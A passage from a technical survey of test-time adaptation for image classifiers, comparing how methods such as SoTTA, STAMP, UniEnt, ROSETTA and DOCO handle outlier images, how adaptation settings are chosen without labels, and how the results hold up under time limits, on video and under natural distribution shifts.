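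The contamination $\kappa$ is the share of outliers. At $\kappa = 0.5$, a batch of 64 images contains about 32 outliers. Fog or noise affects the outliers and the other images alike.

A camera on a van might record random pixels from a failing sensor, a deer when the model has no class for deer, and a car so deep in fog that only its outline shows. The model may have low confidence on all three, but it should handle them differently. It should ignore the random pixels, which contain nothing useful. The deer matters to the driver, but the model should not learn from it as if it were a dog. The car has a correct label, so it is not an outlier, and images like it are the reason for adapting.

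Researchers also have two separate goals. One is to keep outliers from spoiling the updates, which they measure by accuracy on images of known classes. The other is to reject the outliers, so that the van brakes for the deer instead of assigning it to a known class. They usually measure rejection by AUROC, the probability that a random image of a known class gets a more favourable score than a random outlier. Scoring images at random would give an AUROC of 50%.

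### How an outlier does damage

In the last section's example, a feature has the value 2 for class A and 0 for class B, which normalisation turns into +1 and −1 in a balanced batch. If one outlier with a value of 14 joins a batch with 32 images of each class, the mean rises only from 1 to 1.2, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.88. The normalised values become 0.42 for class A and −0.64 for class B, so a single image nearly halves the distance between the classes.

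An outlier also affects learning. In the two-class case, the gradient of the entropy loss is $z\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.22 for an outlier that the model labels with 80% confidence and 0.05 for a known image at 99%. The outlier's gradient is therefore about five times as large, and it changes normalisation parameters that every image shares.

### SoTTA: a memory of confident images

*SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) mixed CIFAR-10-C with an equal number of outliers, which were CIFAR-100 photographs, handwritten digits or random pixels. It also tested attacked inputs. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C images.

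| Method | No outliers (%) | Other photographs (%) | Digits (%) | Random pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Recomputed statistics | 78.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
| Tent | 81.0 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 52.1 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 36.0 |
| RoTTA | 75.5 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 73.6 |
| SoTTA | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 80.0 |

When the outliers are random pixels, most of the loss comes from recomputing the statistics, which loses 23.6 points even without any learning. When the outliers are other photographs, recomputing the statistics loses only 1.8 points while Tent loses 6.7, so most of Tent's loss comes from learning. EATA loses the most in every column even though it skips uncertain images.

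SoTTA, the method of Gong and colleagues, learns from a memory of 64 images. An image enters the memory only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold of 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.66 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.33 on ImageNet-C. As in NOTE's memory, new images replace images of the most common predicted class. SoTTA keeps running averages of the normalisation statistics and uses the sharpness-aware update from SAR.

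The two rules for the memory catch different outliers. With sharpness-aware updates alone, accuracy was 77.9% when the outliers were other photographs and 60.5% when they were random pixels. Adding the confidence threshold raised these to 80.9% and 68.7%, while adding class balance instead gave 78.0% and 77.7%. The model assigns random pixels to only a few classes, so a class-balanced memory can hold only a limited number of them.

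The confidence threshold is harmful by itself. With ordinary entropy minimisation and no class balance, it reduced accuracy to 34.9% on a stream without outliers, far below the frozen model's accuracy, probably because the most confident images come from a few easy classes. Adding class balance raised accuracy to 69.8%, and the sharpness-aware update raised it to 82.2%.

SoTTA loses more accuracy when the outliers resemble the known images. On ImageNet-C, random pixels lowered its accuracy from 39.8% to 39.0%, but CIFAR-100 photographs lowered it to 27.9%, about the same as SAR's 27.6%.

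### Dropping images whose confidence falls

A fixed threshold has to suit every corruption and every stage of adaptation. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) replaced the threshold with a comparison between the adapted model and the frozen source model. The method learns from an image only if the adapted model gives the source model's predicted class at least as much probability as the source model does.

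Each image's update raises confidence in its predicted label, but all the updates change the same parameters. Lee and colleagues found that correctly classified images with the same predicted label produce gradients in similar directions, while the gradients of misclassified images point in other directions. The combined update therefore tends to follow the gradients of the correctly classified images and lower confidence in the wrong labels.

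They tested this with batches in which half the images were house numbers (SVHN) under the same corruption as the CIFAR-10 objects. After 50 passes through the 15 corruptions, Tent's error on the known images was 85.2%, compared with 45.8% without outliers. The comparison rule reduced the error to 15.8%. Recomputed statistics alone gave 15.7%, so the rule prevented collapse, but learning no longer improved accuracy. After a single pass, the rule was slightly better than recomputed statistics alone, with an error of 14.9%.

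The rule depends on the majority being right, and it can discard useful images. If the source model classifies a van in fog as a bus and adaptation corrects the prediction to "van", the probability of "bus" has normally fallen, so the rule drops the image.

Lee and colleagues also used the change in confidence to detect outliers. This change separated correctly classified objects from house numbers with an AUROC of 83.5%, compared with 56.3% for the best standard confidence score. But they measured both after 50 passes of Tent, when the model's confidence meant very little.

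### STAMP: rejecting outliers as well

A model whose updates are protected from outliers may still fail to recognise them. *STAMP* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) measured both abilities on streams with 20% outliers. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10-C, where the outliers were either random noise or images from two of the ten classes that were held out of training.

| Method | Noise: accuracy (%) | Noise: AUROC (%) | Held-out classes: accuracy (%) | Held-out classes: AUROC (%) |
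|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 57.3 | 70.4 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 72.9 | 68.6 | 79.4 | 66.9 |
| Tent | 77.4 | 48.7 | 80.1 | 65.9 |
| SoTTA | 77.8 | 51.7 | 82.7 | 62.7 |
| STAMP | 77.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 69.4 |

SoTTA and STAMP are almost equally accurate when the stream contains noise, but SoTTA's entropy hardly distinguishes noise from known objects. Held-out classes are difficult for every method because an unfamiliar animal looks much more like a familiar one than random pixels do.

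STAMP also learns from a memory of 64 images. It averages the model's predictions over 16 altered versions of each image and admits the image only if the averaged prediction has low entropy and gives the same label as the frozen source model. When the memory is full, STAMP discards an image from the class it has used most in recent updates.

STAMP's requirement to agree with the source model lets in few correctly labelled images under Gaussian noise, because the frozen model classifies only 28.7% of those CIFAR-10-C images correctly. STAMP still reached 80.9% accuracy on that corruption in a test without outliers, compared with 76.1% for Tent. A small set of mostly reliable images is evidently enough for the model to adapt to a corruption.

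STAMP weights each image in memory by $w_i = e^{-H_i}$, where $H_i$ is its entropy, and minimises the weighted average $L$. Because the gradient also passes through the weights, the effect on an image's entropy is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial H_k} = \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}\,(1 - H_k + L)$$

The update raises an image's entropy $H_k$ instead of lowering it when $H_k$ exceeds $L+1$, where $L$ is the weighted average entropy. If $L$ is 0.3 nats, the update lowers the entropy of an image at 0.8 nats but raises that of an image at 1.5. The predictions for high-entropy images thus become even less certain, which makes these images easier to reject. On CIFAR-100-C with house numbers as outliers, the weighting raised AUROC from 75.1% to 82.1%.

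STAMP also reduces its learning rate as adaptation proceeds. This limits the accumulation of errors while conditions stay the same, but it also limits how much the model can adapt if they later change.

### UniEnt: opposite losses for known and unknown

*Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) introduces UniEnt, a three-step method that uses suspected outliers for training instead of discarding them.

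1. It computes an image's features with the frozen source model and finds their greatest cosine similarity to the classifier's weight vector for any class. A high value suggests a known class.
2. It fits two bell curves to the values in the batch, and assigns each image to the "known" or the "unknown" curve.
3. It lowers the entropy of the presumed known images and raises that of the presumed unknown ones:

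$$\mathcal{L} = H_{\text{known}} - \lambda_1 H_{\text{unknown}} - \lambda_2 H(\bar p)$$

The last term spreads the average prediction $\bar p$ over the classes to prevent collapse. A variant, UniEnt+, weights every image by its probability of belonging to a known class instead of splitting the images into known and unknown.

Gao and colleagues tested entropy-based adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, with house numbers as half of each batch. Tent, which lowers entropy for all images, had 79.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 65.4% for separating known from unknown images. Lowering entropy only for images presumed to be known raised these to 85.0% and 81.8%. Also raising entropy for the other images increased AUROC to 92.3% but reduced accuracy to 84.3%.

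The improvement was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where the outliers were harder to recognise. UniEnt with Tent had 37.2% accuracy and 63.9% AUROC, compared with 37.0% and 61.1% for recomputed statistics alone.

### ROSETTA's case against opposite entropy losses

UniEnt's two losses help only if they act on the right images. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (April 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues measured how often simple scores can tell known images from outliers. They tried every entropy threshold and used the true labels to choose the best one. This gave an upper limit on entropy's accuracy of 76.0% on CIFAR-10-C, 70.2% on CIFAR-100-C, 59.9% on Tiny-ImageNet-C and 67.1% on ImageNet-C.

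At 76% accuracy, 48 images in a batch of 200 receive the wrong loss. The model becomes less certain about some blurred cars and more certain about some house numbers. These updates counteract the correct ones. A real system would make more mistakes because it cannot use labels to choose its threshold.

Zhao and colleagues identify a further problem with entropy minimisation. Apart from a constant, the classifier's score for class $y$ is

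$$\psi_y = \|W_y\|\,\|a\|\cos\theta_y$$

where $a$ is the image's feature vector, $W_y$ is the fixed weight vector for the class, and $\theta_y$ is the angle between them. Training can raise confidence by making $a$ longer without improving its direction. If two classes differ by one unit in score, the leading class has a probability of 73%. Doubling the length of $a$ raises that to 88%, but the label stays the same. In their experiments, features grew longer for known images and outliers alike, which made confidence less useful for separating them.

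ROSETTA keeps entropy minimisation for images presumed to belong to known classes but replaces entropy maximisation with two losses. The angular loss, $1-\cos(\mu_c, a)$, turns the features $a$ of a presumed known image towards $\mu_c$, a running average of the features of its predicted class. Lengthening the features does not reduce this loss. The feature-norm loss shortens the features of presumed outliers by penalising the sum of their absolute values, which lowers the scores for all classes.

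If a known image is mistaken for an unknown one, shortening its features probably does less damage than raising its entropy. Scaling all the features down by the same factor would leave the image's label unchanged, whereas raising entropy pushes the class probabilities towards equality. The protection is incomplete because the penalty subtracts the same amount from each active feature, which can also change the direction of the feature vector. ROSETTA still relies on a split between presumed known and unknown images.

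| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C AUROC (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 81.7 | 77.9 | 28.2 | 49.6 |
| Recomputed statistics | 84.2 | 80.4 | 43.6 | 55.9 |
| Tent | 79.4 | 65.4 | 45.8 | 51.3 |
| Tent with UniEnt | 84.3 | 92.3 | 47.5 | 56.3 |
| Tent with ROSETTA | 84.3 | 93.8 | 48.0 | 57.4 |
| EATA with UniEnt+ | 85.2 | 97.0 | 51.6 | 59.5 |
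| EATA with ROSETTA | 85.4 | 97.5 | 50.7 | 60.4 |

ROSETTA's gains over UniEnt are small, and there is still a trade-off between accuracy and outlier detection. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, the angular loss raised accuracy from 85.0% to 85.7%, but adding the feature-norm loss lowered accuracy to 84.3% while raising AUROC from 85.6% to 93.8%. When Zhao and colleagues added ROSETTA to the 2023 confidence-comparison method, the combination detected outliers on CIFAR-10-C slightly less well than UniEnt+ did.

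On ImageNet-C, none of these methods can reject outliers reliably. With Tent and ROSETTA, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images also accepts 95% of the outliers.

### DOCO: unknown classes while conditions change

Severe corruption makes the features of known and unknown objects overlap, so a method that tries to separate them before correcting for the corruption must rely on features that distinguish them poorly. Yang and colleagues address this with DOCO, which freezes a vision transformer and trains a prompt like DPCore's.

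For each batch, DOCO first applies the prompt learned from earlier batches. It then measures each image's distance to the nearest class weight vector and uses it to split the batch into images that look known and images that look unknown. It updates the prompt to match stored source statistics, as DPCore does, but uses only the images that look known. Finally, it applies the new prompt to the other images and classifies them again. If the prompt has learned to remove the effect of fog, a foggy car should now look like a car, while a deer should still look unfamiliar.

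A second loss keeps the similarities between images the same with and without the prompt. It prevents DOCO from distorting a batch of cats and dogs to match statistics from 1,000 classes.

Yang and colleagues ran 15 ImageNet-C corruptions without resets, with outliers making up half the stream. The table averages over six collections of outliers.

| Method | Accuracy on known images (%) | AUROC (%) |
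|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 49.8 | 68.0 |
| Tent | 22.4 | 50.9 |
| STAMP | 51.9 | 73.8 |
| DPCore | 54.1 | 76.2 |
| UniEnt, with EATA | 57.8 | 77.0 |
| DOCO | 61.5 | 82.7 |

The averages combine results that differ widely between types of outlier. Tent's accuracy was 3.8% when the outliers were textures and 55.3% when they were SSB-Hard images, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet. DOCO's accuracy stayed near 61% in both cases, but its AUROC ranged from 95.7% for pictures of plants and animals (iNaturalist) to 65.9% for SSB-Hard.

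Separating the batch gives only a small gain. The harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC was 70.1% for the full method and 67.6% when DOCO trained the prompt on the whole mixed batch. It fell to 65.9% when DOCO separated the images but did not apply the new prompt to the suspected outliers. Those images apparently need the correction too, and some of them show known objects that were mistaken for outliers.

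DOCO assumes that all images in a batch share the same corruption. It also performs poorly when the corruption is extreme. On LAION-C, a benchmark of stronger distortions, it had only 25.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 64.9%, though the frozen model did worse, at 16.2% and 55.2%.

### Adding uncertainty to prototype similarity

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, combine two signs that an image may be an outlier. One is low similarity to the class weight vectors, as in UniEnt. The other is a lack of evidence in the adapted model's raw scores $h_c$:

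$$U = \frac{C}{\sum_c \big(\mathrm{softplus}(h_c)+1\big)}$$

$C$ is the number of classes, and softplus is a smooth function that maps strongly negative scores to values near zero. With ten classes and only strongly negative scores, $U$ is about 1. If one score rises to 10, $U$ falls to about 0.5. Adding the same constant to every score changes $U$ but not the class probabilities, so $U$ is a relative measure and not a calibrated probability of error.

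The UAPA method lowers entropy for images it presumes belong to known classes and raises it for presumed outliers. It also maintains a prototype, or average feature vector, for each class. It pulls presumed known images towards the prototype of their predicted class and pushes presumed outliers away from all prototypes.

With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, UAPA reached 84.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 96.2%, against 84.3% and 92.2% for UniEnt. Replacing UAPA's combined score with UniEnt's two bell curves still gave an AUROC of 95.7%, so most of the advantage comes from the other parts of the method. In the same study, ROSETTA's AUROC was 85.1%, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported 93.8%. The UAPA study used batches of 100 images and Zhao and colleagues used batches of 200, which may explain part of the gap.

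UAPA does not reliably detect outliers from classes similar to the known ones. When Hu and colleagues held out classes from the same image collections as outliers, UAPA's AUROC was 64.3%, the highest of the methods they tested, but it accepted 88% of outliers at a threshold that kept 95% of known images. With a transformer on Tiny-ImageNet-C and only one class per batch, its AUROC fell to 52.7%, close to chance.

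### Two hard cases for confidence filters

Suppose a delivery robot appears on the street and the model labels it "pedestrian" with 99.5% confidence. SoTTA stores the image in its memory. Class balance limits the number of stored images labelled "pedestrian", but many of them could still show robots. STAMP also stores the image if the source model makes the same mistake and the predictions for the altered versions agree. The confidence comparison may exclude the first few robot images, but if robots become common, updates on those images can raise the model's confidence in the wrong label.

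If the network classifies a robot as a pedestrian with 99.5% confidence, a single update from that image is small because the entropy is already close to zero. But confidence-based rejection fails immediately, because the network is more confident about the robot than about many real pedestrians. UniEnt and UAPA can still detect the robot if its features differ from a pedestrian's, but the network learned those features to distinguish known classes from each other, so they may not separate the two. If the features are similar, ROSETTA's angular loss moves the robot's features even closer to those of pedestrians.

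Suppose that wheelchair users are a known class, make up 1% of the stream, and never receive more than 60% confidence. With a threshold of 0.99, SoTTA never stores any of their images in its balanced memory. The model then learns only from other classes, and those updates may move the decision boundary so that wheelchair users fall on the wrong side, as with the absent class in the last section. The confidence comparison can keep an image at 40% confidence if the source model gave it 39%, but a rare class has few images of its own to help raise its confidence.

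UniEnt can do more harm, because if it assigns the wheelchair users to the unknown group, it trains the model to be less certain about them, which makes them look even more like outliers. The same mistake would do less harm in DOCO, which leaves suspected outliers out of the prompt's training but still applies the prompt to them, and does not train the model to reject them. Even if the model misclassified every wheelchair user, overall accuracy would fall by at most one point. The standard corruption benchmarks cannot reveal this problem because their known classes are equally common.

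No confidence threshold can fix both cases, because any threshold low enough to admit the wheelchair users at 60% also admits the robot at 99.5%.

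## Testing whether adaptation beats leaving the model alone

Most of the methods so far beat the frozen source model on the kind of stream they were designed for. Users who don't know what their stream will contain have to fix the settings beforehand, and the method should then help in some conditions without doing much harm in the others. One can judge this by the average gain over the frozen model, the largest drop below it in any condition, the stability of the accuracy over time, and the computation required. The table gives invented scores for two methods.

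| | Frozen model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in fog (%) | 50 | 80 | 56 |
| Accuracy in a crowd of one class (%) | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| Accuracy in clear weather (%) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average (%) | 70 | 75 | 72 |
| Worst loss against the frozen model (points) | – | 15 | 0 |
| Average after a month (%) | 70 | 74 | 66 |
| Time per image (ms) | 10 | 30 | 11 |

Method A has the higher average gain and is more stable, while method B has the smaller worst-case loss and needs less computation. A's lead on average gain depends on how often each condition occurs. If crowds make up half the stream, and fog and clear weather a quarter each, A's accuracy falls to 70%, the same as the frozen model's, and B's is 71.5%. If a new image arrives every 10 ms and the device drops any it can't process in time, A classifies only a third of the images and gets 25% of the stream right. B gets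 about 65% right, which is still less than the frozen model's 70%.

### One setting for every scenario

Boudiaf and colleagues tested how well settings tuned for one scenario work in others. They built 12 scenarios from three sets of ImageNet pictures, with balanced or unbalanced classes, in shuffled or sorted order. They tuned Tent for each scenario and ran it with those settings in all 12. In the worst combination of tuning and test scenarios, accuracy was 66 percentage points below the frozen model's. The largest losses came on sorted and unbalanced streams.

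Next, Boudiaf and colleagues gave each method the single setting with the best average over the 12 scenarios and tested it on seven new ones, including two collections of video. The table shows average accuracies for three networks. They had tuned the settings only on the first ResNet-50. SHOT-IM trains a network to make confident predictions that are spread over many classes, and LAME corrects outputs without changing the network.

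| Method | ResNet-50, original (%) | ResNet-50, retrained (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 52.1 | 53.4 | 67.7 |
| Recomputed statistics | 49.3 | 50.4 | – |
| Pseudo-labels | 52.2 | 45.5 | 69.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 52.1 | 50.8 | 65.3 |
| Tent | 49.7 | 28.5 | 54.0 |
| LAME | 55.7 | 57.7 | 71.2 |

On the network used for tuning, no existing method beat the frozen model by more than 0.1 points. The second ResNet-50 was trained only slightly differently, yet Tent ended 25 points below the frozen version. Pseudo-labels on the transformer were the main exception, gaining about two points.

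LAME's lead also depends on the mix of scenarios. Three of the seven scenarios were sorted streams, which suit LAME, and they account for roughly four fifths of its gain on the original ResNet-50.

### Choosing settings without labels

Tuning a learning rate means trying several values and keeping the most accurate one, which requires labels from the conditions the model will meet. Researchers can't collect those labels without knowing the conditions, and if they had the labels, they could train on them directly. Yet most papers on test-time adaptation list their final settings without explaining how they chose them, according to *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024).

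The table compares ways of choosing adaptation settings without test labels, using the resulting accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the frozen model scores 18.0%. One can choose the setting with the lowest entropy, the most consistent predictions on altered copies of an image, or the densest clusters of similarly labelled features. One can also choose the setting that does best on another labelled benchmark or leaves the adapted model most accurate on source data. AdaContrast trains a network to give altered versions of the same image similar features.

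| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent (%) | EATA (%) | AdaContrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 |
| Consistency | 29.8 | 23.4 | 3.9 |
| Feature clusters | 28.0 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| Another benchmark | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 |
| Source accuracy | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 |
| 100 test labels | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| All test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 |

A criterion for choosing settings without labels fails badly when the method already optimises something close to it. Tent minimises entropy, so choosing the setting with the lowest entropy selects a model that has collapsed. Choosing by consistency fails in the same way for AdaContrast, which is already trained to be consistent. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend using consistency to tune entropy methods and feature clusters to tune consistency methods. This usually comes within a few points of tuning with labels, but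 they used labelled results to find these pairings.

Choosing settings without test labels also worked poorly on longer streams. A method based on feature clusters had selected the best setting for AdaContrast on standard streams, but when the test data repeated ten times, it selected one that gave 7.4% accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. On the repeated CIFAR-100-C stream, Tent reached 28.7% with settings from another benchmark, compared with 60.4% when tuned with labels.

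Tuning with 100 labels usually came within one point of full tuning, although EATA on ImageNet-C fell 3.7 points short. With 100 images, chance shifts a measured accuracy of 60% by about five points, so the labels are enough to rule out settings that make the model collapse but often too few to show which of two good settings is better.

### Estimating accuracy and deciding when to adapt

A user could also keep one setting and watch for signs of failure. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates an adapted model's accuracy by repeating its predictions with random parts of the network switched off. The more often the answers change, the lower the estimate. A collapsed model's answers would hardly change, which would make the estimate too high, so AETTA adjusts for this. Across six adaptation methods, its estimates were on average 19.8 percentage points more accurate than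 those of four earlier estimators. Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to trigger recovery of a failing model.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) develops an alarm that needs no labels and limits the probability of a false alarm. It detected harmful shifts and collapse, but its delay may be too long where failures must be caught quickly. The limit on false alarms depends on an assumption about the label-free measure used in place of the true error, and checking that assumption requires a labelled stream.

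Jhawar and Wang found that leaving the model alone was the best of their five options in 50% of 675 test streams made from CIFAR-100-C and in 46% of 90 made from DomainNet-126. Compared with always picking the best option, never adapting lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on CIFAR-100-C and 1.9 on DomainNet-126. The entropy version of MORPHEUS, an earlier selector, lowered it by 4.1 and 4.9 points, so it was less accurate than never adapting on DomainNet-126.

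A few labels may be enough to make this choice during deployment. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) introduces PORTAL, which chooses for each batch between the adapted predictions and those of the unchanged model. It requests labels until no further label could change the choice, or until the possible gain no longer justifies requesting another. It then uses the same labels to train better candidates for later batches. Although PORTAL breaks the strict rule against using labels, it can need fewer over time because it reuses earlier ones while the relationships between classes stay stable.

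### Counting the time adaptation takes

In most experiments the stream waits until the model has finished adapting. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, removed this allowance. They tested nine methods on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with a ResNet-50, under 16 time limits of three kinds:

- Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system loses those that come while it is busy.
- A user waits for each answer, which loses value with delay.
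- The device has a fixed total of extra computing time, after which the model stays frozen.

With fixed intervals, the score is

$$U = \alpha\,\bar a_{\text{served}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of batches that the system handles and $\bar a_{\text{served}}$ its accuracy on them. In the table, batches arrive every 40 ms in the fourth column. In the last column, an answer loses half its value if it takes 50 ms.

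| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Accuracy without time limit (%) | Score with fixed intervals (%) | Score with a waiting user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 38.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Recomputed statistics | 41.1 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

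CMF is the most accurate method without a time limit, but when batches arrive every 40 ms, it handles only a quarter of them. It could therefore score at most 25%, which is less than recomputing statistics achieves. Across 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, CMF lost to another method in 211 and to the frozen model in 79. ETA was the most accurate method in 103, though it never was on any corruption without a time limit.

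With one second of extra computing time, the methods that compute gradients stopped adapting after about 20 batches, and all but one then scored 0.1%. Sreeram and colleagues trace this to the running estimates of the normalisation statistics, which had not yet settled when the model froze. The low scores therefore reflect stopping partway through adaptation more than any fault in what the methods had learned.

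Time matters much less when the hardware has spare capacity. With batches arriving every 160 ms, the rank correlation between timed and untimed results was 0.97, compared with −0.19 at 40 ms. The main tests used a fast graphics card, shuffled images and a reset before each corruption. Sreeram and colleagues ran tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and found that the best method also changed with the hardware.

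### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts like "a photo of a dog". In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran 15 adaptation methods for such models on 15 datasets, with the same starting models and texts. Eight methods adapt to each image separately, then reset, and seven carry information along the stream of images. The single-image methods all used the same image alterations, but some streaming methods saw many altered copies of each image and others only one.

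TPT, an early single-image method, adjusts the text for each image so that predictions for altered copies of that image become more confident. On ten specialised datasets of subjects such as flowers, aircraft and textures, it raised the accuracy of a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 from 55.8% to 57.8%. None of the later single-image methods in that comparison did better. The best streaming method, ECALP, reached 59.4%.

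Adaptation made the model's confidence less reliable. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 5.7% for the frozen CLIP model, 11.3% with TPT and 32.2% with ECALP. Single-image adaptation also made it slightly harder to tell unknown classes from known ones.

Sheng and colleagues repeated the single-image tests on SigLIP, a newer model with a different training loss. On the specialised datasets, only TPT beat the frozen model, by 0.2 points. On five versions of ImageNet, a method called ZERO gained 4.5 points on average, but three quarters of that came from ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

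Gains also shrank on models that had already received further training on labeled data. On MaPLe, which tunes CLIP's text and image inputs, four of the eight single-image methods lowered accuracy, though ECALP still raised it by 3.2 points.

### Objects tracked through video

In the reordered benchmarks, neighbouring images show different objects of one class, whereas real video shows the same object repeatedly. In *ADVMEM*, Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of about 220,000 images by tracking 23,000 objects from 21 classes through online videos. The repetition is natural, but they added artificial weather and noise. They searched for the best settings for each method, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

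| Method | Shuffled, one frame per object (%) | Whole tracks, random order (%) | Whole tracks, grouped by class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 62.4 | – | – |
| Tent | 46.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| RoTTA | 53.4 | 51.3 | 79.3 |

These are error rates. SHOT-IM had the lowest error on shuffled frames, but on whole tracks it did no better than random guessing, which is wrong about 95% of the time with 21 classes. The order of the images cannot affect a frozen model's predictions, so its error on whole tracks is probably still near 62%. If so, even RoTTA, a method designed for correlated streams, was worse than no adaptation when tracks of the same class followed one another.

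Alhuwaider and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to separate the effect of repeated images from that of shared classes. RoTTA's error was 27.6% on a correlated stream of distinct images, but 66.8% when they filled the batches with duplicates to imitate video. Benchmarks that only reorder distinct images can therefore greatly underestimate a method's error on video.

The proposed remedy, also called ADVMEM, fills the method's memory before deployment with artificial images for every class. Each image starts as random noise and is adjusted until the model gives it the desired label. When whole tracks came in random order, this lowered the error of a memory-equipped SHOT-IM from 93.4% to 48.9%. When tracks were grouped by class, it helped much less, lowering RoTTA's error from 79.3% to 75.5%.

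### Natural shifts

Cygert and colleagues also tested datasets without artificial corruption, including ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test set. The table gives each method's change in accuracy from the frozen model, in percentage points. The methods were tuned with all the test labels, so these figures are close to the best the methods could do in this set-up.

| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | ImageNet-V2 |
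|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | +13.4 | +2.8 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| SAR | +13.3 | +5.8 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| EATA | +18.0 | +6.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| AdaContrast | +15.3 | +3.4 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| MEMO | +7.0 | +4.7 | −0.7 | +4.5 |

Gains on corrupted images poorly predicted the size of gains on other benchmarks, and on DomainNet-126 they didn't even predict whether adaptation would help or hurt. MEMO gained least on ImageNet-C and most on ImageNet-V2. Gains probably differ because noise or fog shifts a network's feature statistics, which recomputing them largely corrects, whereas a sketch lacks the colours and textures that the network relies on.

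Batch size also affects whether adaptation beats the frozen model. Cygert and colleagues used batches of ten, which give noisy statistics. On 20 passes through DomainNet-126, Sójka and colleagues measured 54.7% for the frozen model, 54.0% for EATA with batches of ten, and 61.9% for EATA with batches of 64.

*Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on one dataset on others that differed in the people shown, how the pictures were collected and the labelling standards. Adaptation improved performance by up to 11.34%, but the best method varied. Tent and SAR did best on clean target data, methods that align features did best when the target was noisier than the source, and methods that adjust a typical example of each class did best when the datasets were very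 different.

Differences in labelling standards between datasets limit what any of these methods can achieve. If annotators in one dataset label a face "fear" and those in another label it "surprise", nothing in the unlabelled picture reveals the difference.

The liver-ultrasound and body-worn-sensor tests in earlier sections, where the hospital or user changed, also gave results that varied with the method. There are too few of these tests to establish how well corruption benchmarks predict performance in clinics or on personal devices.

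### Which gains hold up

Some researchers who develop adaptation methods reply that better designs can avoid much of this fragility. Sójka and Cygert, who had worked on the tuning study, later tested teachers fixed at the source weights. In their experiments, AdaContrast with a fixed teacher reached 64.4% accuracy over 20 passes through DomainNet-126 with batches of 64, and 63.2% with batches of ten. Both are well above the frozen model's 54.7%, and switching to the fixed teacher required no new tuning.

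A fixed teacher also made a badly chosen learning rate less harmful. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, AdaContrast with a fixed teacher scored 40.4% at its usual rate and 32.7% at 50 times that rate, while the original version scored 18.8% and 12.4% at the same two rates. A fixed teacher did not help every method this way. RoTTA with a fixed teacher fell from 32.9% to 4.1% at only ten times the usual rate.

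Simpler methods can also beat the frozen model. With batches of 64, EATA and RDumb, which resets the model regularly, did so on all five long benchmarks in the same study, including two with natural shifts. With batches of ten, both did worse than the frozen model on DomainNet-126.

Choosing a stronger pretrained model can provide much of the benefit of adaptation. Sójka and colleagues tuned the learning rate with labels for several networks on 20 passes through ImageNet-C. Adaptation raised a ResNeXt-50's accuracy from 21.1% to at most 42.7%. A frozen vision transformer scored 39.8% on the same images, so switching networks would have brought most of that gain without any risk of collapse. Adapting the transformer added at most 3.7 points. Similarly, Sheng and colleagues found that a frozen SigLIP model scored 73.9% on the specialised datasets, while the best adapted CLIP model with a ResNet-50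 scored 59.4%.

A strong model does not always make adaptation unnecessary. Two other networks in Sójka and colleagues' test, a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt, started at only 28.3% and 29.1% accuracy and gained at most 2.6 and 4.3 points, so adaptation can help little even when much error remains. The choice of method also matters, since SAR nearly doubled a vision transformer's accuracy in Niu and colleagues' experiments.
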